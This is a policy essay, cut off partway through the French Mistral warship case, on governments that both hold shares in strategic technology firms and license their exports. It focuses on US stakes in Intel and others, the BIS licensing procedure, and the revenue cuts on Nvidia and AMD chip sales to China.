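# When the state is both investor and export controller of strategic technology firms

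## How governments license exports and hold shares in firms

The United States Department of Commerce has owned shares in the chipmaker Intel since August 2025, when it took a 9.9 percent stake for about $8.9 billion. The department also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides which American chips, machines, software and technical know-how may go to which foreign buyers. The commerce secretary is therefore responsible for both a large investment in Intel and the office that can block Intel's sales abroad.

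Some governments have a financial interest in firms whose exports they license. This arrangement is old in the arms trade. In the United States it has recently spread to chipmaking, and officials have discussed extending it to the makers of advanced AI. Observers disagree about how it affects licensing, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how a government processes licence applications and what it gets when it buys a stake in a company.

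### What needs a licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or knowledge of it, to a foreign buyer or person. The licensing authority is the minister or agency that grants or refuses it. Most ordinary goods need no licence. Controls apply to things that could help someone fight a war or build a weapon. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, a Congressional Research Service paper, lists the items controlled in the United States as arms, dual-use goods and technology, certain nuclear materials, and items useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

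Dual-use items, such as advanced semiconductors and radars, have both civilian and military uses (GAO 2025). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the export control system as a way to manage security risks while helping legitimate trade. American licensing officials therefore consider trade whether or not the government owns any shares.

In the United States, the State Department handles arms exports, with a technical and security review by the Department of Defense, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles dual-use items and some military ones (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Other countries give export licensing to a single minister, or even to a regional government.

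Knowledge is hard to control because it can leave a country in an email or a conversation. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence for it. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. BIS keeps a control list of items and an Entity List of foreign organisations that face special restrictions, including the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. It can also send a single company what officials call an "is informed" letter, saying that a particular export now needs a licence, as it did in June 2026 over the AI developer Anthropic's models.

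### One application, from filing to decision

When an American firm applies to sell a controlled radar component to a buyer abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must follow the timetable in *Part 750*, the chapter of federal regulations on processing applications. Within nine days of registering the application in its electronic system, BIS must check the item's classification and ask for anything missing. It must then tell the firm that it needs no licence, approve the sale, announce an intention to refuse, or send the file to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application.

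A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approving the license, with or without conditions, or refusing it. If it recommends refusal, it must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. When all the agencies involved agree, the review can end by about day 39.

If departments disagree on an application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which also has 11 days to vote, and then five more to appeal to the President. The time limits for the whole process, starting with the first nine days, add up to 90 days, by which time the regulations require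 either a decision or a referral to the President.

The Secretary of Commerce chairs the review board and can convene it to consider an application without being asked. For a firm like Intel, this is where one person comes closest to being both investor and licensing authority. The Secretary cannot dictate the result, because the board decides by majority and the head of any dissenting department can appeal to the President. No step in the procedure requires anyone to ask whether the government owns part of the applicant. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does direct officials to look at ownership, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes this as foreign ownership of the consignee, the party that receives the goods.

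A license review can take longer than the 90-day limit because the clock stops while the firm answers questions or negotiates conditions, while American officials check the buyer's reliability, and while they wait for a foreign government's assurances about how the buyer will use the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A government shutdown slowed its work for 43 days that year.

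An export license covers only the items, uses and parties named in the application. It limits goods to a stated quantity and value, and normally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as reports from the buyer or a ban on sharing the technology with nationals of particular countries. Before denying an application, BIS sends the firm a notice giving its reasons, so far as national security allows, and any changes that might lead to approval. The firm has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the firm then has 45 days to appeal.

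The US Bureau of Industry and Security can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice, and can order a shipment already on its way to turn back.

Much of the discretion in export licensing lies in setting the review policy for a whole class of exports, which affects every later application in that class. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from the position that they should refuse a license, while under "case-by-case" review they weigh each application on its merits. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that in January 2026 the administration moved some advanced chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that met security and other conditions.

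BIS's own figures suggest that licensing can vary widely under the same statute. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, by its successor's count, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. BIS published the comparison to flatter its present leadership, and it sets four years against nine months. Even after adjusting for the different periods, the rate fell by more than 90%.

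### What a state can hold in a firm

Ordinary shares bring a claim on profits and a vote. In the simplest case, a government with a 10 percent equity stake owns a tenth of the company and has a proportional claim on its profits and assets, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

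A state that fully owns a firm takes all the profit and bears all the losses. It appoints the board and through it sets the firm's strategy, including how hard to pursue foreign orders. A state with a majority stake shares the profit with other investors but can usually still outvote them on the choice of directors. A minority stake brings a smaller share of the profit and, formally, only the influence of any shareholder that size. How much influence that is depends on the other owners. For example, a state with 30 percent of the votes will often get its way if the other shareholders are thousands of small investors.

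The academics Aldo Musacchio and Sergio Lazzarini distinguish states that run companies as majority owners from states that hold minority stakes and mostly stay out of management. The Council on Foreign Relations' *State Capitalism in America* (2025) cites this distinction to argue that the United States now fits neither type, because it holds small stakes but has great leverage over what companies do. That seems right, but the shares can explain little of this leverage, since the government can also influence companies through tariffs, contracts and export licenses.

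A passive stake is a minority stake that gives the state little control over the company. The state has no board seat and normally votes as the board recommends, as with the US government's stake in Intel. Some newer American stakes carry no votes at all. These terms limit the state's power over the company, but a licensing decision that raises the share price still benefits a passive owner as much as an active one.

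States can also buy securities that let them acquire common shares later. In July 2025 the Pentagon paid $400 million for preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, reports that the stock pays a 7 percent dividend and that the Pentagon can convert it into common shares at $30.03 each. The deal included a warrant, the right to buy about 11.2 million more shares at the same price. A warrant carries no votes until its holder uses it to buy shares, but it gains value when the company's prospects improve.

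A golden share lets the state veto certain company decisions named in the share's terms, with little or no financial stake. In June 2025, President Trump made one a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. That share carries no conventional economic interest, according to the *Government Ownership Dashboard* of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, though Cato has also complained that it gives the president extensive control over the company. A government whose only holding is a golden share earns nothing directly when the firm's exports grow.

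A government can also take a share of the proceeds of licensed sales without owning any of the firm. In 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of what they earn on certain sales to China in exchange for permission to make them. CSIS describes this as a portion of revenue and the Council on Foreign Relations as a portion of profits. The difference matters because a cut of revenue pays the state on every sale, even one that loses money. Either way, the state gets no votes in the company and receives nothing unless it grants the licence.

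Many European and Asian governments have long held shares in defence firms. France owns part of Thales, Norway owns half of Kongsberg, India controls Hindustan Aeronautics, and state-owned groups build most of China's weapons.

### Subsidies, purchases and promotion

Governments also favour strategic firms in ways that involve no dual role, and the closest to shareholding is a subsidy. A government that gives a grant has spent the money whatever the firm later sells abroad. One that makes a loan normally gets back a fixed sum with interest, so it needs the firm to survive but gains little more if the firm thrives. A shareholder, however, gains from each additional profitable sale. Subsidies and shareholdings can overlap. Under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that pays for American chip factories, the Biden administration required recipients of direct funding to share excess profits with the government,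 though the Council on Foreign Relations judges that this was mainly meant to get companies to forecast honestly. Most of the money used to buy the Intel stake was grants that the company was already due to receive.

A government has another kind of interest in firms it buys from. A defence ministry wants its arms supplier to stay solvent and charge low prices. Foreign orders can help with both, but the ministry receives no share of the export earnings.

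Export promotion is the hardest of these to tell apart from the effects of ownership, because both make a government keen on sales. In 2025 BIS repealed a rule that had barred firearms exports to 36 countries, saying it had ceded markets to foreign manufacturers. That view did not depend on the government owning shares in any gunmaker. The 2018 Act likewise requires officials to assess how a proposed export would affect the American defence industry. So when a government approves a sale by a firm it partly owns, the approval alone is weak evidence that ownership was the reason.

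### How much the United States owns

No federal agency publishes a list of the government's holdings. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found them spread across the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal bank that Congress set up in 2018 to invest in development projects abroad.

The tallies that most people cite come from two think tanks, which count different things. *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts deals announced since January 2025 that involve shares or similar instruments, including the DFC's. The Cato Institute counts each company once, however many deals it has signed. It includes pending deals, unexercised warrants and the US Steel golden share, but leaves out the DFC's investments because Congress expressly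 authorised them. Later figures come from press reports, including 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese finance site's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, and from Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

| Date (2026) | Count | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | 30 deals, $26.7 billion | Equity and quasi-equity, DFC included | Roytburg |
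| 30 July | 37 deals, $27.6 billion | Council on Foreign Relations tracker, DFC included | Hillman |
| 28 October | 40 companies | Cato method, DFC excluded | Ehsan |
| 29 October | 43 deals in more than 40 companies, about $30 billion | Shares and warrants; dollar total from the Council on Foreign Relations | 金融界 |
| 19 November | 40 companies | Cato method, DFC excluded | Klaassen |

Ehsan attributes the gap between the totals of 40 and 43 to the DFC, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Council on Foreign Relations tracker already contained six DFC deals in July, twice the gap. The choice between counting companies and counting deals must matter too. Both totals include arrangements without a final agreement. On 22 October, for instance, Commerce signed letters of intent, which precede binding agreements, with four companies, two of them fusion developers, for $389 million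 in research awards that would give it non-voting stakes.

The dollar totals measure money committed, and the holdings can be worth far more. The government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel was worth about $41 billion in late October 2026, after a peak of $61 billion, because Intel's share price had risen. The number of companies, however, overstates how far the government's roles as investor and export controller overlap. The portfolio includes miners and a company competing for Venezuelan oil business, and BIS licences are probably a minor concern for such firms. The overlap is most serious among makers of chips and quantum computers.

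The overlap between investing and licensing also involves more departments than the Intel case alone would suggest. In Hillman's July figures, Commerce had announced 24 deals, Defense seven, Energy two and the DFC six. These add up to 39, against a total of 37, so some deals evidently involve more than one agency. Commerce, Defense and Energy are three of the four departments that review dual-use licence applications. The fourth, State, has no deals of its own in the tracker.

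The legal basis for many of these stakes is uncertain. Congress has clearly authorised only a few bodies to hold equity, chiefly the DFC and the Small Business Administration, as a former assistant secretary of defense explains in the Financial Times' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. For the rest, the administration relies on the CHIPS Act, other supply-chain laws and the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure the supply of goods the military needs. Earlier governments used these laws for grants, loans and similar support, and the former official calls using them to acquire shares potentially illegal. MP Materials warned investors in July 2025 that a court or a later government might find its agreement with the Pentagon unauthorised or void. Intel shareholders have since sued the company's board and the government, arguing that officials had no right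 to demand shares in return for CHIPS Act grants.

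## Four views of what ownership does to licensing

Even if the courts uphold the American stakes, it will remain unclear whether a government that owns part of a firm treats that firm's export applications differently. Some writers think ownership makes a government lax. Others think it gives the government more control over what leaves the country, that it hardly matters, or that its effect depends on whether the officials who hold the shares also influence the licences. Only critics of the recent American deals say much about export licences directly. French officials and the OECD write about state ownership in general, so their arguments need some extension to apply to licensing.

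### Ownership loosens control

Lincicome (2026), an economist at the Cato Institute, makes the bluntest case that a government's financial stake biases its licensing decisions. *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga* objects to Washington's cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China, which President Trump set at 25 percent for the more advanced H200 chip in December 2025. Lincicome argues that officials who decide whether a sale threatens national security should not also collect a commission on it, because the commission "adds inappropriate weight to one side of the regulatory scale". Congress can forbid the conflicts of interest that arise from officials' private investments, but in this case the bias is itself government policy.

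Lincicome concedes that it is hard to say whether the money affected any approval, but considers the point almost irrelevant. His argument is therefore partly about propriety, since a rule against commissions could be right even if no commission ever changed a decision. A prediction that ownership loosens licensing, however, needs a mechanism, and Cato's writers offer more than one.

Lincicome (2026) points out in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* that tariffs and subsidies usually help many firms at arm's length. A stake gives the government an interest in one company's operations, share price and survival. The share price matters politically because anyone can look it up. According to Lincicome (2026) in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, Trump boasted in June 2026, when Intel's shares had risen more than sixfold in ten months, and was quieter after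 they fell almost 40 percent by August. Refusing an export license for a large Intel order would lower a share price the president had boasted about.

The government's financial interest is also hard to shed. Lincicome doubts that the government will sell its shares, because private investors would leave too. Klaassen, writing in the legal journal Lawfare, sees no exit strategy for the new stakes, unlike those in past bailouts. During the 2008 financial crisis, officials could expect to be rid of their carmaker shares in a few years.

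A 2025 Cato Institute commentary argued that government equity makes a rescue more likely, because politicians have strong reasons to prop up a company they have bought into. The commentary does not mention export licences as a means of rescue, but they would be a convenient one, because approving a doubtful export costs the treasury nothing and appears in no budget.

The same commentary suggests that the government's stake in Intel could distort the licensing of other companies. In its hypothetical example, Apple prefers to have its chips made by Intel's Taiwanese rival TSMC. The president announces that Apple should use Intel, and adds that he would hate to see Apple's application for an export licence fail. Looking only at how officials handled Intel's own applications would not reveal this kind of bias. Something similar reportedly happened with tariffs. Lincicome recounts that when Apple's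 chief executive came to the White House in August 2025 to seek an exemption, Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed him to use Intel's factories. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between the two companies.

The best American evidence for loosening is the chip trade. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* describes Washington undoing, in return for an arbitrary fee, controls it had spent a decade building. But on 16 November 2026 the administration also announced new limits on China's use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, as PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) reported. This is only weak evidence against the view that the government approves whatever brings in money. The 25 percent charge falls on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, so closing the overseas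 route need not reduce Washington's commission, and might even send some buyers back to the route that earns it.

### Ownership strengthens control

France has a published doctrine on when the state should own shares. According to a summary by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the doctrine has since 2017 put companies that matter to national sovereignty first, notably in defence and nuclear power. The second category is public-service companies, and the third is failing companies whose collapse could threaten the economy or the country's independence. The state's largest listed holdings include the aerospace and defence groups Airbus, Safran and Thales.

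The head of the Agence des participations de l'État, which manages these holdings, justifies them in its *Rapport d'activité 2023* by describing the state as a strong and stable shareholder that brings money and a long view, and goes where private investors cannot or will not. A budget report from the Sénat calls the industrial holdings an instrument for consolidating the defence industry. An official told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that the state owns shares in public-service companies when it judges that regulation alone will not protect the public interest. He was not talking about arms makers, but a defender of state shareholding in defence could similarly argue that the state needs to own shares because rules alone will not keep sensitive technology in safe hands.

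American supporters argue similarly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America Incorporated* (2025) argues that forty years of light regulation let American industry move abroad, and that the pandemic, the chip shortage and China's rise have discredited the model. CSIS notes that American firms compete with foreign rivals whose governments absorb their losses, and that shares can provide more patient capital. In Grabenstein's *What you need to know about the government's 10% stake in Intel* (2025), CSIS researcher Sujai Shivakumar describes Intel as caught in a loop in which customers stayed away because they doubted its future, and it lacked a future because customers stayed away. The government's money helped break the loop. *US Explores State Capitalism*, from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, adds that Germany, France and Italy have all used state investment to protect critical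 industries.

These are arguments for keeping a firm alive and domestically owned. They extend to export control because a country can only control the export of technology it still has. A bankrupt chipmaker may sell its patents and lose its engineers to other employers, and a licensing office can do little to prevent most of that.

The stronger claim is that an owner can control a healthy firm better than a regulator can, because it knows more and can order more. A licensing office learns of a sale when the firm applies. A director appointed by the state may hear about it a year earlier, while the firm is still pursuing the buyer. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025) advises governments to set up regular reporting from the firms they own, so that they have a true picture and can react in time. An owner with enough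 votes, or a golden share that covers the right decisions, can also block actions that no export licence covers, such as closing a plant at home. It can also replace the managers, which matters most when the state owns the whole firm, because a fine would only move public money from one account to another.

In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would halt steelmaking at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, though it intended to keep paying the workers there. Lincicome reports in *The Conspicuous Fist*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that Lutnick telephoned the chief executive to say the president would not allow it, and that the furnaces are running again. The government used its golden share to keep an old plant making steel, without a new regulation or a fine. A government that can stop a sale through its shareholding can also push one, and owning the shares doesn't determine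 which it will do.

The state's information advantage also shrinks quickly as its stake does. The OECD says all shareholders in a listed company should receive the same information at the same time, and the state should get no privileged information through its contacts with the auditors. So the state, as an owner, learns the most about a company it owns outright and, if it follows those rules, no more about a company like Intel than a pension fund does. The government's stake in Intel is also passive. *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, published by the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, calls it "capital without control, ownership without governance". Supporters who want ownership to improve oversight would need a different kind of stake, which is why Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which ownership mechanisms would strengthen public oversight of AI companies and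 which would only share out the gains.

Some French insiders reject the case for state shareholding. Institut Montaigne's *L’impossible État actionnaire ?* (2017), by a former head of the shareholding agency, argues that a state and a shareholder think in incompatible ways, and that direct state holdings in listed companies do much more harm than good. It accepts that state control is sometimes justified. Otherwise it recommends tools other than shares, and a manager whom politicians cannot instruct from day to day.

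### Ownership matters little

Much of the writing on the arms trade explains sales by alliances, regional rivalries and jobs, without considering who owns the exporter. Few people defend this omission at length, but there is a good argument for it. A foreign government that is refused missiles takes offence whether the state or a pension fund owns the factory. Workers who would lose their jobs vote either way. Private firms also lobby ministers, who listen because they want an arms industry to exist whoever owns it. On this account, state ownership adds only a little to the existing pressure to approve sales.

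Washington's treatment of companies it does not own supports the argument that influence does not depend on ownership. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the government has used export controls and tariffs to extract payments from private firms, including Apple and Nvidia, and to steer their investments. Companies can also influence the government. According to a House committee release quoted in Hall's *Everyone's Missing the Biggest Bombshell in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), the head of BIS sent Nvidia's general counsel draft security conditions for H200 sales to China, and the lawyer passed them to Chinese customers, who suggested edits. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reports that critics have asked whether Lutnick's friendship with Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to lax oversight of the company's chip sales.

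These episodes show that a firm can have close access to its licensing authority even when the state owns no stake in it. They are weaker evidence that money does not matter, because Nvidia was paying the government a percentage of the sales in question. Someone who thinks ownership is unimportant could accept that a percentage of sales sways officials and still argue that a stake of a few percent does not.

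Foreign policy overrode money at one point in the H200 affair. A bipartisan group in Congress, whose members stood to earn no commission, tried to stop the sales. Persuasion reports that Beijing eventually blocked the deal after finding a domestic alternative. Some chips probably still reached China, since Lincicome estimates that the arrangement had earned Washington as much as $333 million by September 2026.

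Research on regulation outside export control offers some support too. A study of half a century of American electricity prices found that the rates of private, for-profit utilities were more likely to move with the election calendar than those of government-owned ones, though private rates also followed costs more closely. The finding shows only that private ownership does not prevent political influence over regulation, and setting electricity rates for voters is very different from approving missiles for a foreign army.

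Lincicome partly agrees. He wants the government to sell its stakes at once, but says the real remedy is to reduce its influence over the economy and limit export controls to the most serious items. If official discretion is the main problem, selling the shares would remove one temptation but leave officials with the power that leads firms to seek their favor.

### The effect depends on who holds the shares and who grants the licence

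The OECD gives governments non-binding advice on how to own companies well, without taking a side on whether they should own them. Its guidelines, which governments adopted in 2015 and revised in 2024, call for a clear separation between the state's role as owner and any other role that could influence the market for its companies, especially regulation and policy-making. A state that makes policy, regulates a market and owns a firm in it is both "a major market player and an arbitrator". The guidelines advise governments to guard against both real and perceived conflicts of interest. They also recommend putting all the state's holdings under one body and keeping that body separate from departments that buy from the companies.

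By that standard the American arrangement fails on nearly every count. Three of the departments with stakes also review export licences, and one of them, Defense, buys weapons from firms in the portfolio. Yet the OECD guidelines may not apply to most of the stakes, because they cover only companies that a state controls through a majority of the votes or an equivalent power. A minority holding counts only if something else gives the state effective control, and a golden share counts if its powers are wide enough. Intel, in which the state has a passive 9.9 percent stake, probably falls outside the guidelines, while US Steel is more likely to be covered. Cato's worry about a commission, by contrast, applies even when the state has no control.

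France reformed along these lines. According to the Cour des comptes (2017), the national audit office, a 2003 report deplored the confusion of the state's roles towards its companies, and the government created its shareholding agency the next year as a remedy. *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance*, published on a law school's corporate law forum, the CLS Blue Sky Blog, makes the strong claim that strategic ownership succeeds only when governments separate the roles. Its model is Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, which professionals run at a distance from ministers.

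Some quantitative evidence for separating ownership from regulation comes from telecommunications. Economists compared what regulators in European Union countries let the established telephone company charge new rivals for connecting to its network. The charge was higher where the state owned more of the established company, but rules protecting the regulator's independence from the government weakened this effect. This is about as close as the social sciences come to testing the OECD's claim, and it suggests that the OECD is right that ownership biases a regulator and that independence reduces the bias.

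An independent regulator would be more valuable for export licensing than for connection charges, but it is also harder to get. Connection charges are public, and a rival that thinks them unfair can complain, as the OECD says it should be able to. When a ministry wrongly lets a state-owned firm sell radars to a hostile army, there is no competitor to object, and the people harmed are mostly abroad and may never hear of the licence. Yet governments regard arms sales as foreign policy and seldom leave them to an official whom no minister can overrule. Two ministries may be formally separate, but if they report to the same prime minister, both will know when the prime minister wants a sale.

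### Where the views part

The table sets out what each view leads one to expect.

| Question | Ownership loosens control | Ownership strengthens control | Ownership matters little | Separation decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stake add much to the state's interest in a sale? | Yes, more so as the stake or cut grows | Yes, but the state also gains an interest in guarding the firm's technology | No, because jobs and alliances weigh far more | Yes, for officials who answer for the shares |
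| Do owners approve what others refuse? | Often | Less often, and they stop some sales before anyone applies | No more than for private firms | Mainly where one body owns and licenses |
| Do state-linked firms obey better? | No, because they expect protection | Yes | About the same | Yes, if the regulator is free to punish them |
| Does separation help? | Somewhat, though selling the shares helps more | It may hurt, by cutting licensing officials off from what the owner knows | Hardly | Yes |

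If profit sways officials, a revenue cut should loosen licensing most, ordinary shares less and a golden share not at all. If officials are instead protecting a firm they don't want to fail, a small stake in a struggling company could sway them more than a large stake in a thriving one. The sums so far suggest that protection or political credit matters more than revenue. Lincicome calls his figure of $333 million "neither chump change nor a fiscal gamechanger". It is tiny relative to the federal budget, but a president could still gain political credit by announcing the deal.

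A state-linked firm with no penalties may be following export rules closely, as supporters of state ownership expect, or the regulator may be reluctant to punish a firm that belongs to its own government. The OECD acknowledges that enforcement against state-controlled companies causes friction inside governments, and tells states not to exempt them. Violations uncovered by foreign investigators or journalists are therefore better evidence of how well these firms comply than the penalties their own governments impose.

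The four views disagree most about separating the state's roles as owner and regulator, including whether separation is desirable at all. The OECD holds that separation solves most of the problem and still leaves room for necessary co-ordination. Lincicome thinks the only way to limit the conflicts is to end the government's stakes. For those who value ownership as a source of information, separation defeats the purpose, because what the state's director hears in the boardroom is useful to export control only if it reaches the licensing office. A government could let the owner share information with the licensing authority but not give it instructions. In practice, though, an official who passes on information about a sale can easily make clear what outcome he hopes for.

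### Why single cases rarely settle it

The evidence for these views is mostly stories about particular firms, which reach the public indirectly. Governments often keep refusals secret to spare a foreign buyer embarrassment or to protect the firm's business. Many refusals are never made formally, because a company may not apply if a friendly official tells it that a sale has no chance.

Approval rates can mislead when a state-owned firm consults the ministry before applying. Suppose a private firm and a state-owned firm each have 100 possible export sales, and the government would refuse 20 of each. The private firm applies for all 100 and gets 80 approved, a rate of 80 percent. The state-owned firm first asks the ministry informally, drops 15 sales it learns would be refused, and applies for the other 85. It also gets 80 approved, a rate of 94 percent. The higher rate looks like favouritism,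 but the government applied the same policy to both firms.

Scandals distort the picture in the other direction, because routine licensing decisions about state-owned firms rarely make the news. State ownership also attracts scrutiny. Lincicome lists favours that followed government stakes, including an air traffic control contract for the parent of a Pentagon-backed missile maker and a one-year waiver for Intel from a ban on foreign-made factory robots. He also notes that other firms got the waiver and that none of these transactions is necessarily improper. The government's portfolio has more than 40 companies, many of them in defence, so some would have won federal contracts in any year.

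It is also hard to tell whether owning shares leads a government to favour a firm, because governments buy into firms they already want to succeed. MP Materials runs the only American rare-earth mine, and Intel, according to CSIS, is the only US-headquartered company able to make advanced chips, so any administration would be reluctant to damage either of them. The Biden administration, which held no Intel shares, awarded the company $8.5 billion in grants and $11 billion in loans, as Grabenstein recounts. Political connections can also produce favours without any shareholding. Lincicome cites a 2024 study that found politically connected firms were more likely to win grants from the 2009 stimulus, though they created fewer jobs than others.

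Sometimes the state gets its stake because a firm needs a licence. Lincicome writes that some of the American deals appear to have depended on the government granting a permit, a subsidy or another privilege. DeHaven (2026), in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*, describes a company, Pure Lithium, that could refuse the administration's demand for control. He notes that refusing is harder for a company that needs a federal permit or is waiting for money the government has promised. Firms that depend on a federal decision will therefore be in the government's portfolio more often than others, and many will get their permits because the permit was part of the bargain. State-backed firms would then get approval more often than other firms, but this would not show that owning shares had made officials more lenient.

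Ownership may also change what a firm tries to export. The Cato Institute notes that Intel, which earns three-quarters of its revenue abroad, has warned investors that having the US government as a major shareholder could hurt its foreign business. If wary customers buy less, Intel's exports could fall even as licensing officials become more generous.

Comparisons that hold some of these factors constant are more useful than any single scandal. Researchers can compare a state-linked firm with a private firm that sells similar goods under the same controls, or follow one firm as its ownership changes. The timing of an ownership change needs checking, though, because governments choose when to buy. An administration that has privately decided to allow sales to a foreign market has good reason to buy the exporter's shares first.

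## What a government gains from approving a sale and loses by refusing

Whether a stake sways officials depends partly on how much money a single licence brings the government. Suppose an American company wants to sell $1 billion of controlled goods abroad and expects a 30 percent margin, or $300 million. If officials approve the sale, the government collects 21 percent of that profit in federal tax, or $63 million, whoever owns the company.

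If the government also owns 9.9 percent of the company, as it does with Intel, its share of the $237 million left after tax is about $23.5 million, though it gains only if the company pays a dividend or the share price rises. A 15 percent share of revenue, the rate that Nvidia and AMD accepted in 2025, would bring in $150 million.

A cut that large also reduces the government's other two receipts. If the company can deduct the cut before tax, its profit falls to $150 million, the tax on that profit to $31.5 million, and the government's claim as a shareholder to about $11.7 million.

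| What the government gets from the $1 billion sale | Without a revenue cut | With a 15% cut, deducted before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at 21% | $63.0 million | $31.5 million |
| Claim of a 9.9% stake | $23.5 million | $11.7 million |
| Revenue cut | none | $150.0 million |
| All three | $86.5 million | $193.2 million |

A government that already owns the shares gains about $107 million from the $150 million cut, because it would have received the rest anyway as tax and its share of profit. If the company can't deduct the cut, its tax stays at $63 million, the other shareholders bear more of the cut, and the government's total rises to about $222 million.

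The revenue cut gives officials a much stronger direct interest in approving a sale than the shares do. The government would have to own about 63 percent of the company to earn as much from shares as from the 15 percent cut. Even if the profit margin doubled from 30 to 60 percent, a 9.9 percent stake would earn only about $47 million. But if the margin is only 15 percent, the cut takes the whole profit and the company has no reason to sell.

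These sums also overstate what the government loses by refusing. A chipmaker with a full order book that can't supply one customer will supply another and pay much the same tax on the profit, so its shareholders lose little too. But if the government takes a share of the revenue from licensed sales, it loses that entire share when it refuses the licence. The loss is also larger for goods built for a single buyer, such as a warship fitted out for a particular navy, because they are harder to sell elsewhere.

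### What the sum leaves out

A shareholder cares about the value of the company as well as this year's profit. Suppose the licence opens a market worth $1 billion every year, and investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit. Approval would add about $4.7 billion to the company's market value and about $470 million to the value of the government's 9.9 percent stake. The $150 million cut, collected every year, would be worth more than the gain on the shares in the long run. But that gain could appear on the day of the announcement, and so could the loss if officials refused. Investors often guess a decision in advance, which spreads the change in share price over weeks or months.

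Other shareholders have more to gain than the government does. In the example, they receive about $213 million after tax if officials approve the sale without taking a share of the revenue, and about $107 million if officials take one. Gains of this size give them good reason to hire lobbyists. Taking a share of the revenue gives the company less reason to press for the licence and the government more reason to grant it.

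Approving a sale can also protect jobs and keep an industry alive, whether or not the state owns the firm. France's home market is too small to pay for developing and building advanced weapons, according to the Cour des comptes' *Le soutien aux exportations de matériel militaire* (2023), so the country needs exports to keep an independent arms industry. Nearly 900 officials work to support those sales.

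Ownership gives one French office an additional interest in arms exports. The armament directorate, part of the armed forces ministry, represents the state as shareholder in arms companies, collects royalties and buys weapons for French forces. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, reasons that the directorate's role as shareholder should lead it to maximise the companies' export margins, and that as a customer it can hope those margins will hold down prices at home. But under one type of intergovernmental contract, which France had used only with Belgium by the time of the audit, the directorate must also assure the foreign buyer that the price is reasonable, and so has a duty to limit those margins.

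The diplomatic harm from a decision is the hardest to quantify. Approving a sale may anger allies, while refusing one may lose a customer for years. Criticising a customer can also lose sales. In 2020 Egypt bought two frigates from Italy's Fincantieri instead of France's Naval Group. The Cour des comptes attributes this partly to France's criticism of Egypt's human rights record.

The state's potential loss on export insurance can exceed all its direct receipts from a sale. A French exporter can buy a state-backed policy that pays if the French government blocks the sale. In the example, the company spends $700 million making the goods. If officials refused the licence after the goods were finished, and nobody else wanted them, a policy covering 95 percent of costs would pay out $665 million, more than ten times the tax at stake. The government would then have a strong financial reason to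 approve the sale, even if it owned no shares in the company.

The Cour des comptes found that France's losses and threatened losses on insured military exports over the previous decade came from embargoes and licence refusals by exporting countries, not from buyers who failed to pay. French insurance policies have been able to cover an American refusal to release a component since 2010, and a German refusal since 2017.

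### The Mistral warships

The largest of those losses involved two Mistral helicopter carriers that France agreed to sell to Russia. Each can land 450 soldiers and 70 armoured vehicles and also serves as a hospital and command post. Russia asked to buy Mistrals in 2009. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement in January 2011, and in June the shipbuilder DCNS, now called Naval Group, signed a contract with the Russian arms trader Rosoboronexport. Landing craft added later brought the price to €1.2 billion. DCNS was to deliver one ship in November 2014 and the other a year later.

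DCNS's chief executive, Hervé Guillou, told deputies in the Assemblée nationale that the French state owned 64 percent of the company and that the defence group Thales, itself partly state-owned, held 35 percent (*Audition de M. Hervé Guillou, président-directeur général de DCNS*, 2015). He said that the state and DCNS had been together at every stage of the talks and had faced no competing bidder. The prime minister had promised in writing to do everything possible to let DCNS carry out the contract. Senator Robert del Picchia (2015), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, put the contract's employment at about 1,000 jobs over four years.

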